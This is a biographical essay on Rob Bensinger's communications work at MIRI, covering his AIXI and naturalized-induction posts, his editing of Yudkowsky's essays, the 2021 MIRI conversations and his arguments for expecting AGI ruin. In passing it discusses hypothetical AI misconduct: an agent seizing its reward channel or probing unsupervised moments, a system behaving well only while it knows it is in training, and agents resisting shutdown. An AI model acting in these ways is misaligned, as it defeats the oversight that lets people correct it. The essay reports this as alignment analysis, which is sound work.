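# Rob Bensinger's career at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

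## Joining MIRI and explaining an open research problem, 2013 to 2014

Rob Bensinger works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. He joined in 2013 and is one of its longest-serving communications staff. He worked on much of MIRI's writing before outsiders read it. He edited the book version of essays by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and has turned colleagues' notes into published arguments, so it isn't always obvious whose views a text expresses. On his profile at the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, Bensinger asks readers to take his posts as his own views unless he indicates otherwise, and adds that he and his employer "agree about an awful lot."

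The institute he joined was small and had just changed direction. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a third-party chronology, Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it ran a public conference, the Singularity Summit, which it sold in late 2012. It took its present name in January 2013 and announced that April that it would put less effort into outreach and more into mathematical research on "Friendly AI," its term for smarter-than-human AI that is good for people. Researchers now mostly speak of alignment, the problem of making a capable AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. MIRI held five workshops on logic, probability and reflection in 2013.

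Three colleagues recur in Bensinger's career. Yudkowsky, a decision theorist, also started LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, in 2009. He used essays from his blog as its initial content, and Bensinger posts there as RobbBB. Nate Soares was an engineer at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013. He became executive director in 2015 and later president. Malo Bourgon joined in 2012 after a master's degree in engineering and rose through operations to become chief executive, according to MIRI's *Our Team*.

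### The records of his arrival

MIRI lists 2013 on its staff page as the year Bensinger joined, but doesn't give a month. It announced his hiring publicly on 13 March 2014, when it listed "Robby Bensinger" among its recent hires, alongside Soares and two others. MIRI described him as a part-time worker who was writing up open problems in Friendly AI with Yudkowsky, and said his current project was to explain the problem of naturalized induction.

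The two dates are compatible. MIRI's March notice gave no starting dates, and Bensinger was publishing on the subject before it appeared. By 22 December 2013, a commenter on LessWrong had linked to the first post in his series, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. So he probably began part-time during 2013, and MIRI announced several people at once the following spring.

His title in those first months is less clear. Neither the 2014 notice nor MIRI's later staff entries confirm that he was a "research assistant", though that would be a fair description of the work. Timelines lists him as outreach coordinator until March 2016. MIRI lists degrees for many of his colleagues but no earlier study for him. It gives only his research interests, which are value theory and the relationship between philosophy and psychology. He draws on both philosophy and psychology in the posts, using Descartes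 and debates about conscious experience to make a point about software.

Yudkowsky wrote out his thoughts on the problem on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Bensinger then worked out how to arrange this material as a series and wrote the drafts, and several people, including Yudkowsky, commented heavily on them. The aim was to describe open problems "using as little Eliezer-time as possible." This account comes from a note under Bensinger's first post, which he credits to "Luke," presumably Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director at the time. In the post of 18 March 2014, Bensinger says he is channeling Yudkowsky's arguments and supplying some of his own. He thanks his reviewers but warns that they don't necessarily endorse everything in the post.

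### An agent outside its own world

Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that it is physically part of. *Naturalized Induction*, a reference entry Bensinger wrote with others, describes the task as building a prediction algorithm that treats itself, its data and its conclusions as made of the same physical stuff it is reasoning about. People do this without noticing, but the best mathematical theory of prediction doesn't, and most of the series is about why.

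That theory is Solomonoff induction, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Take a string of bits *x* that an agent has observed so far, and consider every computer program whose output begins with *x*. Give each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, so that short programs count for more:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is a universal computer and ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits. The probability that the next bit is 1 is *M*(*x*1) divided by *M*(*x*0) + *M*(*x*1). No real machine can compute the sum, because it would have to determine how infinitely many programs behave. Admirers of this method treat it as an ideal for real predictors to approximate.

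AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, turns this predictor into an agent. At each step it receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, and sends out an action *a*. Its hypotheses are programs *q* that take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards. It drops every program that got the past wrong, then picks the action that begins the best plan up to some horizon *m*:

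$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_t+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the total weight of the programs that would produce a given history. The bracket is the reward that history would bring. The maxima choose the best action at each step, and the sums alternating with them average over the possible responses.

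In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) reduces the setup to two machines, Alice the agent and Everett the environment, which only pass bits to each other. Suppose Alice assigns 25 percent probability to each of four hypotheses: Everett always sends 0, always sends 1, copies her last bit, or reverses it. She sends a 1 and gets a 1 back. That rules out "always 0" and "reverses," and leaves the other two at 50 percent each. If Alice's goal is to receive 1s, she should now send 1 forever, since she would get a 1 back under either remaining hypothesis.

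This reasoning is sound, but the setup lets Everett influence Alice only by sending her a bit. He can't overwrite her memory or crush her, and she has no hypothesis in which he does, though real environments do such things to computers all the time. Bensinger calls agents of this design Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate things that interact. A Cartesian agent can learn a great deal about the world but cannot represent a pill that rewrites its memories.

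### The anvil

If a robot running AIXI dropped an anvil on its own processor, its observations would stop. A person watching could predict this, but on Bensinger's account AIXI could not, because every hypothesis it considers is a program that keeps printing observations. It could only predict which observations would follow the impact. In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Bensinger guesses that a robot that had spent its life observing a lab would predict that it would keep seeing the lab, and that one that had noticed grit on its lens might even predict a clearer view once the camera was gone.

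Bensinger argues that an obvious patch, letting some of the programs halt, would still leave the agent favoring programs that continue. If the instruction to halt adds *k* bits, then for a program that reproduces the whole past and halts at the anvil, there is another that reproduces the same past and continues. The second program is *k* bits shorter, so it gets 2<sup>*k*</sup> times the weight. Because both programs match every observation before the impact, none of those observations can change the ratio between their weights, and after the impact there is no agent left to update.

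Years later, a commenter named Cole Wyeth pointed out that even standard AIXI gives some weight to histories that end, because some programs loop forever without printing anything more. Wyeth saw no reason why such a program couldn't sometimes be the most plausible one. That seems right, and it means AIXI isn't entirely unable to predict its own end. But it doesn't show that AIXI would give that weight to histories that end when the anvil falls.

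*The Problem with AIXI* is mostly a dialogue between "Rob B" and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia's most practical idea is to train AIXI to avoid danger. A supervisor would reduce the reward slightly whenever the robot edged toward a cliff or started to lift an anvil, and AIXI would learn to keep away without needing the concept of death. Rob B objects that AIXI would be learning to predict what its supervisors consider dangerous, so it would expect no penalty from a hazard they had missed. He adds that small punishments near the cliff's edge are no evidence against a large reward at the bottom, so a good Bayesian would have reason to investigate. Worse, AIXI would notice that punishments arrive only when someone's hand is near the button, and would want to find out what happens when the hand is gone.

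More computing power doesn't fix the design either. AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable programs, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most length *l* that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. AIXItl itself needs roughly *t*·2<sup>*l*</sup> steps per cycle, so it isn't among the programs it considers.

Bensinger treats the anvil as one symptom among several. An agent that maximizes only its reward input does best by seizing control of that input, whatever its designers meant the reward to represent. An agent that doesn't model its thinking as dependent on its hardware also has no good way to judge an upgrade. This mattered to MIRI because it expected AI to become powerful partly by improving itself. When a commenter on *Bridge Collapse* suggested that the blind spot might make Cartesian machines safer, Bensinger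 replied that they would more likely never become general intelligences. He worried that careful researchers would spend their time on such machines while a sloppier project built something dangerous with a different approach.

### What a bridge hypothesis adds

AIXI links the world to experience by a fixed rule that the agent perceives whatever the hypothesized program prints. Bensinger wants to replace this rule with a bridge hypothesis, a claim about which physical states go with which experiences. The agent would hold this hypothesis with some probability and could change it in light of evidence.

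In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, he illustrates the problem with an imaginary agent named Cai, whose model of the world is a three-by-three grid of white, black and gray tiles that change by fixed local laws. Cai believes it is the black tile in the middle. It sees only the four neighboring tiles, which appear to it as cyan, yellow or magenta. After seeing sixteen color patches, four at each moment, it has to guess the next four.

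Two theories fit everything Cai has seen so far. In the first, the bridge is simple (black looks cyan, white looks yellow, gray looks magenta), but the physics has several laws with exceptions. In the second, the physics is a single law, that adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades, but the bridge has an exception for a gray tile to the north, which looks cyan, as if it were black. The theories disagree about the tiles Cai can't see and about what it will see next. So an agent has to weigh the complexity of both its bridge and its physics. If bridges can have any complexity, Cai could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with each atom linked to some elaborate experience. But if Cai must use the simplest possible bridge, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own sensations.

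*Bridge Collapse* lets the agent's bridge hypotheses refer to parts of the agent itself. Cai now has a body made of tiles, with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right, and its goal is to turn as much of the grid gray as it can. One of its bridge hypotheses ties its color experiences to the tiles that make up the sensor. Cai can then use ordinary cause and effect to predict that if something smashes those tiles, its color experiences will stop, its actions will no longer track the world, and fewer tiles will end up gray. This gives Cai a reason to dodge the anvil without its programmers having to list anvils as something to fear. The same reasoning would cover a change to the part of its body that holds its goals.

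The posts don't include the mathematics. An agent would need a rule for how much probability to give each combination of physics and bridge before seeing any evidence, and Bensinger had none to offer. He has Xia complain that "let's be more naturalistic" is a bumper sticker, not an algorithm, and that his alternative might turn out to have worse flaws than AIXI once written down. Rob B agrees that this is a completely reasonable worry. Bensinger's assignment was to explain the problem, and he was open about how far that was from solving it.

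### An objection from a parent

Near the end of the dialogue, Rob B argues that it must be possible to do better than AIXI, because people don't drop anvils on their own heads. A LessWrong commenter, Cyan, replied that Cyan's own kids would have done so long ago if they hadn't been watched. If human children also need supervision and experience before they understand the danger, perhaps AIXI's only problem is that it hasn't had enough of either yet.

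Bensinger agreed with some of this. He wrote that a naturalized design might be necessary for reasoning well about changes to oneself but wouldn't be sufficient, and that large, representative data sets matter as well. He said his criticism would fail if AIXI started without a conception of death and eventually arrived at one. In another thread, he wrote that a newborn makes the mistake for lack of data, while AIXI makes it because of its initial assumptions, which more data won't necessarily correct.

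Wyeth, who had discussed the anvil problem with Hutter, reported Hutter's view that it won't matter in practice, because an agent can build a model of its body by watching its own hand through its own camera. This is a decent answer for arms and cameras. But Wyeth's summary makes an exception for the hardware that produces and stores the agent's action bits, which is close to what worried Bensinger. An agent could know its body in detail and still treat whatever chooses its actions as located somewhere else.

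People who worked on AIXI took the posts seriously but were not persuaded. Bensinger showed drafts to three of them and posted their comments anonymously. One called the dialogue "way more thoughtful than the average critic of AIXI" but complained that it read like the raw transcript of a conversation. MIRI kept working on the problem and later renamed it "embedded agency". *Embedded Agency* (2019), by MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts Alexei, an agent who stands outside his world and whom AIXI models well, with Emmy, who is made of the same pieces as everything around her.

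## Editing Yudkowsky and writing up colleagues' arguments, 2015 to 2022

Bensinger's next large job was editing *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an ebook of selected essays by Yudkowsky that MIRI released on 12 March 2015. The selection came from hundreds of essays on how people reason and go wrong, which Yudkowsky posted from November 2006 to September 2009, first on the economics blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong. Readers call these essays the Sequences because many of them form linked series.

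### Turning a blog into a book

On 3 March 2015, Bensinger announced a book of about 340 essays, arranged in 26 sequences and six books. He had added 58 posts, removed 105, and reordered and cut the material on quantum physics and metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true). He wrote the introductions and said the new content was "nearly all my doing."

A reference entry on the book that Bensinger co-wrote gives a final count of 333 essays from the Sequences. Each of the six books also has a supplementary essay by Yudkowsky, which brings the total to 339. The 333 are a bit under half of what Yudkowsky wrote for the two blogs in those years, so much of the editing was choosing and ordering essays. The posts on quantum physics, for example, now come nineteenth among the 26 sequences, after the ones on reductionism. Bensinger hoped to make the essays easier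 to get into and to see as a whole.

He credits Alex Vermeer with guiding the book to completion and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with checking all of it for readability and consistency. Soares and dozens of volunteers proofread parts of it.

One reader complained that the book's examples needed more editing. Bensinger had left Yudkowsky's voice alone. He warns in his introduction that the book is "frequently personal and irreverent" and draws on Yudkowsky's experiences with his parents and on old chat-room conversations.

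The print edition brought a heavier revision. In *Announcing a new edition of "Rationality: From AI to Zombies"* (2018), MIRI offered the first two volumes, *Map and Territory* and *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, for $6.50 and $8, and planned to release the other four "over the coming months." In September 2026, MIRI's page for the book still included that sentence and listed only two printed volumes. Readers who want the rest have to use the older electronic edition or the audiobook.

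### Random error and bias

Bensinger's own essay, *Biases: An Introduction*, opens the book. In it, he says that Yudkowsky could state concisely what had taken Bensinger years of studying analytic philosophy to absorb. He then asks the reader to imagine an urn with seventy white balls and thirty red ones. Someone draws ten balls and guesses the contents from them. If exactly three are red, which happens in about 28 percent of random draws, the guess is right. Otherwise it is wrong, but the errors are random, so they cancel out on average and tend to shrink as the sample grows.

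If the white balls are heavier and sink, someone reaching in from the top will draw too many red ones, and reaching in again will repeat the mistake. More data may not help with this statistical bias, and can even make the estimate worse.

Bensinger then turns from biased samples to biased thinking. If red balls could treat your brother's rare disease, you might overestimate how many are in the urn because you want there to be many, even if nothing is wrong with the sample. Cognitive biases of this kind are systematic errors in how people in general think, so he doesn't treat them as signs of bad character. In one of his examples, most people asked whether a shy man named Steve is a librarian or a salesperson go by the stereotype and forget that the United States has seventy-five times as many salespeople as librarians. Shyness would have to be seventy-five times as common among librarians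 to make the odds even.

Knowing about a bias is rarely enough to protect people from it. In one experiment Bensinger cites, people predicted that learning a painting was by a famous artist would make it harder to judge neutrally. It did, but afterward they said they had been objective. Studying biases can even make the problem worse, because people start to see bias in everyone but themselves.

Bensinger concludes that a list of biases is not enough, and that readers need to understand why good reasoning works. He has less evidence for this remedy than for the problem, and relies mainly on a finding about the sunk cost bias, the tendency to stick with something because of what one has already spent on it. Taking more accounting courses reduced this bias, but years of financial work made no difference. The finding covers only one bias and one kind of course, and Bensinger compares the book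 to such training only "to the extent this volume does its job."

### The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations

In 2021 Bensinger took on the opposite kind of editing, publishing arguments almost exactly as they happened. That September, MIRI began a series of discussions on the chat service Discord about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a human can. Yudkowsky thought the situation was grim and that the field had made almost no progress on alignment. Several of the people MIRI invited were more hopeful. The series page on the Effective Altruism Forum lists Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and Richard Ngo, who had by then moved to OpenAI. Soares moderated the first conversations.

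Bensinger edited and posted the logs, and Matthew Graves helped with much of the formatting, according to *2021 MIRI Conversations*, the series page on LessWrong. They fixed typos and a handful of confusing sentences, reordered some messages so that replies followed what they answered, and withheld the names of people who didn't want to be cited. In its index of the conversations, MIRI calls the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw."

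Although the transcripts were raw, Bensinger chose what to publish around them. When he posted a related chat between Yudkowsky and some anonymous invitees, he prefaced it with a quotation from Soares, who gave odds of around 85 percent that AGI would arrive by 2070. Bensinger added this because the participants had said little about timing and he thought readers would need the context. He also got Yudkowsky to keep a prefatory note brief. In that note, Yudkowsky asked people not to describe anything he said as his "main" argument, because he had fitted his replies to Ngo's questions. Bensinger respects this in his short index summaries by reporting what Yudkowsky argued or predicted at each point without ranking the points.

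Bensinger also spoke in Christiano and Yudkowsky's debate about how suddenly AGI would arrive. Christiano expected people to scale up existing technology over decades, with its impact growing gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky expected AGI to come as a surprise and very quickly become able to save or destroy the world. Christiano compared AI to the Wright brothers' airplane, which needed a lot of improvement before it mattered economically. Bensinger wrote out his "maybe-wrong" models of what each man was saying before giving his own view.

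Bensinger thought that predicting what the first AGI could do depended on understanding computer science and human cognition, and that the history of other inventions was of little help. Suppose someone in 1800 learned that new physics would one day allow a bomb that could level a city. To estimate what else the bomb might do, they would need to know about the physics, and the record of boat and building sizes would hardly help. Bensinger added that humans had already taken over the world through general intelligence. He thought that still relying on the base rate for all technology after that was like walking into a bookstore and worrying that it might not have your book because most stores don't sell books.

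Shah wasn't persuaded. He argued that if discoveries in many other fields hardly ever have a large immediate impact, there may be an unidentified reason for this that also applies to AI. He would start at something like 5 percent and move only if he learned something specific. Totally new physics would be a good reason to move in the case of the bomb, but he didn't see why a human brain should be a different kind of thing from existing neural networks. Bensinger accepted that the form of argument was valid, but doubted it was strong enough to make a sudden jump absurd. I think Shah had found the weak point in the analogy, since it is persuasive mostly because of the new physics. But Bensinger replied that he was reasoning from a known case, humans, and didn't need AGI to involve any mystery.

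Bensinger posted the last log on 28 February 2022 and opened a discussion of the whole series. Two days later, several participants took questions on LessWrong. The hosts offered to post questions there for anyone without an account in *AI views and disagreements AMA*, their notice on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the series discussion, one reader admired the openness but noted that the logs ran to 198,846 words and asked whether anyone would summarize them. Bensinger said he didn't plan to go beyond the "extremely cursory job" he had done in the index. He hoped others would write detailed partial summaries that included their own views.

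The debate ended without much agreement. Ngo concluded that arguing further with Yudkowsky would probably run into the same underlying differences. He thought it would be more productive to try to understand Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to rederive its conclusions, and then look for clearer points of disagreement.

### A challenge to the AI companies

In December 2022 Bensinger published two posts about the organizations trying to build AGI, each opening with a note on who had contributed what. He introduced the first, *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022), as "a write-up by Rob of a point Eliezer wanted to broadcast." Soares helped edit it and endorsed the main points. Bensinger also distinguished the three men's views in the text, giving Yudkowsky's impression of the companies, Soares's "personal guess", and his own hope that all three of them were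 wrong.

On 24 August 2022, OpenAI set out its approach to alignment in a blog post. The company planned to train AI systems with human feedback, train others to help people evaluate work that is hard to check, and eventually have AI do alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with this approach, which Bensinger described as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI." Yudkowsky had told Ngo part of his objection the year before. He argued that an AI that could solve alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered even more dangerous than engineering nanotechnology.

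They praised OpenAI for having a plan and making it public. Writing a plan down forces a project to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot inconsistencies and revise the plan as they learn more. Outsiders can then debate it, and organizations can compete to have the most sensible one. Bensinger asked Anthropic and DeepMind, the other major AGI developers that professed concern about human extinction, to publish plans too. The plans could include branches for different outcomes and leave sensitive parts vague, but they had to be more concrete than building AGI first and being conscientious afterward.

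It seemed to Yudkowsky that neither company had a plan, not even a secret one. Soares guessed that individuals there had plans, or pieces of plans, that their organizations hadn't agreed on. Bensinger acknowledged in a footnote that nobody had shown the companies a draft, so these views might be mistaken or out of date.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to that. One argued that people take MIRI seriously whatever it writes, that Bensinger was paid for this work, and that contacting the companies would have taken him little effort. Bensinger replied that he liked having the option of sending drafts but didn't want it to become a requirement, because many people with good criticisms would then never publish them. He thought it was often better to "screw up in public" and take corrections in the comments. He also promised to prominently share any replies from the two companies,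 especially if they showed that MIRI was wrong. This is a reasonable case for candor, but the critic was right about this post, because whether a company has a plan is a factual question that an email might have answered.

### The answers

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, responded within days, thanking the commenters and saying he'd be excited to see more critiques. He also published a longer defense, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), though he didn't expect it to persuade most people on LessWrong. He argued that OpenAI needed only to align a system that could make more progress on alignment than people can, rather than solve every alignment problem.

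The answers from the other two companies are less clear. A later commenter listed a DeepMind statement of 7 March 2023 and an Anthropic one that they dated 8 March 2022, apparently mistaking the year. Both companies therefore published something within about three months, but the commenter didn't show that either was responding to the challenge.

OpenAI later made its plan more ambitious. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a July episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Leike described a new team that he led with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027, using 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave Soares a chance to criticize another of the company's plans by sharing a draft before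 it came out. Soares later published his remarks as *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*.

The second challenge in Bensinger's title was for readers. Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking of writing up their own criticisms of OpenAI's plan, but first wanted other people to write criticisms that would make theirs unnecessary. They asked readers to flag any points they had heard from MIRI staff. Several people wrote full posts, and others replied in the comments.

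One commenter argued that training can select only for behavior, and that an intelligent system has reason to behave well during training whatever it wants. In that case

$$P(\text{behaves well}\mid\text{aligned})\approx P(\text{behaves well}\mid\text{misaligned}),$$

and by Bayes' rule good behavior leaves the odds of alignment where they were. The argument works only for systems that understand they are in training and can act on it. Another commenter suspected that OpenAI was betting on exactly this gap, and expected models to become useful research assistants well before they were any good at deception.

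A third reader wrote a numbered list of objections and marked the ones borrowed from MIRI. The biggest objection was that OpenAI relied on trial and error. A more general complaint, which applied to nearly every item, was that the company had given no way to notice if its assumptions were false. The challenge had mixed results, judging by how much of the list was the reader's own. The reader could vouch for only three points as original and said that all of their thinking about alignment was heavily inspired by MIRI.

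When someone also asked about MIRI's own plan, Bensinger answered that it had no organizational plan for solving alignment. It had put everything into a set of research directions from 2017 to 2020, and concluded in late 2020 that they were moving too slowly to offer much hope. Now it was making sure that ideas with even a "tiny scrap of hope" got funding, at MIRI or elsewhere. He argued that a plan is crucial for organizations building AGI, which MIRI was not doing. He again added a note on authorship, saying that colleagues had given him input but that he was speaking from his own understanding and wasn't trying to capture anyone else's view perfectly.

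### Paraphrasing Soares

The second post, *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, followed on 7 December. Bensinger wrote most of it from Soares's notes and openly presented it as a paraphrase, because Soares had no time to put everything in his own words. Another reason he gave was that the post felt "a bit less like a Nate-post than usual," since Yudkowsky had wanted MIRI to praise OpenAI and Bensinger himself had wanted to share more of MIRI's thinking about such organizations. "Than usual" suggests that he had helped with earlier posts that went out in Soares's voice.

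The second post corrects any impression from the first that MIRI supported OpenAI. Soares thought OpenAI affected the world almost entirely through its capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful, and that this effect was bad. He thought the same of DeepMind and the AI labs at Google and Meta. In his view, all of these labs, including OpenAI, should pause, or at least stop publishing their advances. He thought a single company could do some good by stopping even if its rivals didn't, because humanity would have a little more time.

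Soares argued partly that alignment was short of research that has to be done step by step, while experiments on more powerful models mostly helped with research that can go faster if more people work on it at once. He thought researchers still had plenty to study, since their understanding of existing systems was far behind what those systems could do. He accepted that some alignment work would need experience with real AGI. But he thought some errors would be fatal and expected at most a few years to act once AGI arrived, so most of the understanding had to come beforehand. He didn't want a permanent ban on AGI. Bensinger explains in a footnote that MIRI's leaders thought never building it would forfeit nearly all of the future's value.

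Soares still liked much of OpenAI's charter and its willingness to talk to critics, and he ranked it about level with DeepMind and perhaps a little behind Anthropic, which published less. Bensinger relayed the compliments but warned that nobody should take them as encouragement to stay in the business or join it.

A reader named Zoe then posted a summary and invited corrections. Bensinger approved her first two points and rewrote the third. She had made it sound as if Google's and Meta's labs were also unusually careful, and as if Soares opposed capabilities work in every situation. Soares thought such work could be good in some contexts, but not now. Zoe changed her summary to match.

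## Writing under his own name as RobbBB and @robbensinger

Bensinger also argued for his own views throughout these years. He posts on LessWrong, on X as @robbensinger, and on the forum for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. His LessWrong and Alignment Forum profiles have the same notice that he speaks for himself. He often tries an argument on X first. In June 2024, for example, he copied over from X his response to a report by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Bensinger agreed that AGI and superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) were coming soon, but thought Aschenbrenner's arguments for this had "a lot of holes."

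### Ten reasons to expect ruin

For a while, Bensinger explained his pessimism by pointing people to Yudkowsky's long list of technical problems. On 18 April 2023 he gave his own reasons in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which grew out of a thread on X. MIRI also put it on its website. He and his colleagues use "AGI ruin" to mean AGI destroying humanity or its future.

Bensinger starts with how good AI could become at science. Human brains can do astrophysics, though evolution never selected for it. He uses "STEM-level AGI" for an AI that matches this general human ability in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. He expects such an AI to overtake human scientists almost at once. His reasons are that people can barely multiply two long numbers in their heads, while engineers can design software for such work and run it on more hardware. He compares this to the board game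 Go, where AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best within about a year.

Bensinger thinks the danger comes from plans, whether or not the AI is self-aware. If someone picked a plan at random from all those that would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a human brain as software), he thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. This is because a task that hard goes better with more resources and fewer threats, and people use resources and could build a rival AI. He expects machine learning to produce systems that are more like random plans than like human ones, because human plans depend on a lot of complicated brain machinery that developers aren't copying.

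His other reasons mostly concerned how unprepared he thought people were. AGI could well be five or fifteen years away, and nobody knew how to align it. New safety-critical software usually fails in ways its makers didn't expect. As of April 2023, neither the field nor the wider world was taking the risk seriously. Developers could train systems only on examples of behavior, and couldn't supply real examples of an AI killing people. They also had no way to look inside an AI that was designing nanotechnology and check that it was thinking only about one room. Bensinger thought people could address each difficulty individually, but that together the difficulties made the situation very dark.

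Some people told him that the future is too hard to predict to justify so much worry. He agreed that it is hard to predict, and called the situation "extremely dire, but not hopeless." But he thought the main concern was simple enough to fit in a tweet. He also thought that many paths led to disaster and few to a good outcome, so uncertainty didn't make the odds 50-50. As Yudkowsky had put it, a lottery ticket either wins or loses, but that doesn't give it an even chance of winning. Bensinger didn't consider this argument decisive, since NASA usually launches rockets successfully even though many things have to go right at once.

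In a footnote, he included an exchange in which Aryeh Englander put a harder version of the objection to Yudkowsky. Englander wondered whether Yudkowsky's whole way of thinking about the problem might be wrong, and suggested that if more optimistic researchers had some chance of being right, the estimate of the risk should come down. Yudkowsky replied that hard problems always attract optimists who haven't seen the difficulty, so anyone who deferred to them could never notice that things had become really bad. This is a good reason to ignore optimists who have missed the difficulty, but it doesn't help an outsider identify them.

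Commenters on *The basic reasons* objected more to the random plans. Quintin Pope, a critic of MIRI's arguments, wrote that the usual training method doesn't pick at random from all the networks that would perform well, and that networks trained on human data pick up at least some human-like tendencies. Another commenter suggested that Bensinger needed only a weaker claim, that an AI's plans will differ from people's much more than people's plans differ from each other's. That claim is easier to defend, but the size of the difference depends on the details of training, so a thought experiment about random plans can't settle it. Bensinger had admitted in a footnote that neither random nor human plans were a particularly good approximation of machine learning systems.

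Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2021, called the post "a terrible framing" for beginners. He thought the core worry was agents that try to achieve goals, and Bensinger had described a version of that worry as a misconception.

On 12 December 2021, while still publishing the MIRI conversations, Bensinger posted *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment*. In 2023 he mentioned having written about "small glimmers of hope," and warned that people far more hopeful than he was would have very different reasons. He recommended that readers look at optimistic sources too before becoming as confident as he was. He also wrote that he would be outright optimistic if he learned that AGI was 200 years away.

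### An argument with premises

The philosopher David Chalmers had asked for a standard source that laid out the case for AGI ruin as premises and a conclusion. Bensinger answered in May 2023 with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He called it artificial because he thought people came to expect ruin by weighing many kinds of evidence, and not by following a short proof. He posted it without waiting for his colleagues to endorse it. In simpler words, his premises are:

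1. Without breakthroughs in alignment, a STEM-level AGI that understands its situation and doesn't value human survival for its own sake will want to kill all humans if it can.
2. Without such breakthroughs, STEM-level AGIs won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will make early STEM-level AGIs powerful enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone if they want to.
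4. If those breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time, then, given premises 1 to 3, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone.
5. The breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

Bensinger usually used "early" to mean within five years of the first time a developer correctly recognizes that it can build a STEM-level AGI within a year. He thought extinction could plausibly come within three months of that point.

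Parts of premises 1 and 2 are fairly modest. For example, Bensinger argued that developers who make no effort at alignment will build systems with dangerous incentives. But the conclusion also depends on his much stronger claim that the most careful developers will fail, which he based partly on MIRI's experience. Its researchers had tried to describe an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down, and couldn't find a coherent formula, because an agent can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running. He also thought it would be very hard to give an AI even the part of human morality it would need to do ambitious things safely, because nobody can foresee all the ways it might cause a catastrophe.

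Premise 5 matters just as much but has less support. Bensinger didn't think MIRI had written a central argument for it, and explained that his colleagues were much more interested in changing the situation than in describing it. He acknowledged that the premise was stronger than he needed, since a breakthrough could come and still not be enough, and he only "weakly" predicted that there would be none. A fairer test of his view is therefore whether any breakthrough will be big enough.

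One reader asked whether a human counts as STEM-level. If so, the reader argued, that level of ability can't be enough for what Bensinger called a "pivotal act," such as using an AGI to prevent other AGIs from destroying the world. Bensinger agreed that at least some people qualify and that the weakest STEM-level AGIs couldn't perform one. But he expected developers to get from those to far more powerful systems within a few years. He suggested that a million chimpanzees would fail to build a superintelligence even with billions of years to work on it, while top human scientists would succeed if they had enough time. He roughly had in mind an AI on the scientists' side of that line.

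His answer addresses the definition, but it makes the argument depend heavily on speed. Several readers thought he was overrating intelligence, because science also needs experiments, which take time. One pointed out that intelligence won't shorten an hour-long centrifuge run. Bensinger wrote that with decades between STEM-level AGI and catastrophe, people would have far more time to try things, fail and make policy. If the readers were right about speed, he would have to give up much of his pessimism.

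### Asking other people what they thought

In May 2021, two years before these essays, Bensinger sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk to find out how many shared his worries, and 44 of them answered. He directly contacted MIRI's research team and people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI passed the survey on.

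In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Bensinger reported answers to two questions about how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The first asked about this happening because humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety, and the second about it happening because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20 and 30 percent, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent. Individual answers ranged from about 2 percent on both questions to more than 95 percent on both.

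Bensinger warned against drawing strong conclusions. People's views might have affected whether they replied, and many who did reply added caveats that the averages hide. One respondent didn't know whether a wonderful future that could have been even better should count as "drastically less." Nobody gave DeepMind as their affiliation. MIRI staff were only slightly overrepresented among respondents who named an employer, at 19 percent, compared with about 15 percent of the people he asked.

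In 2017, he had predicted that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five organizations would give more than a 10 percent chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently ruin much of the future's value. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents who best fit that description (58 percent) did so on the most similar question. He thought the field might have changed since 2017, but accepted that the result cast some doubt on his original claim.

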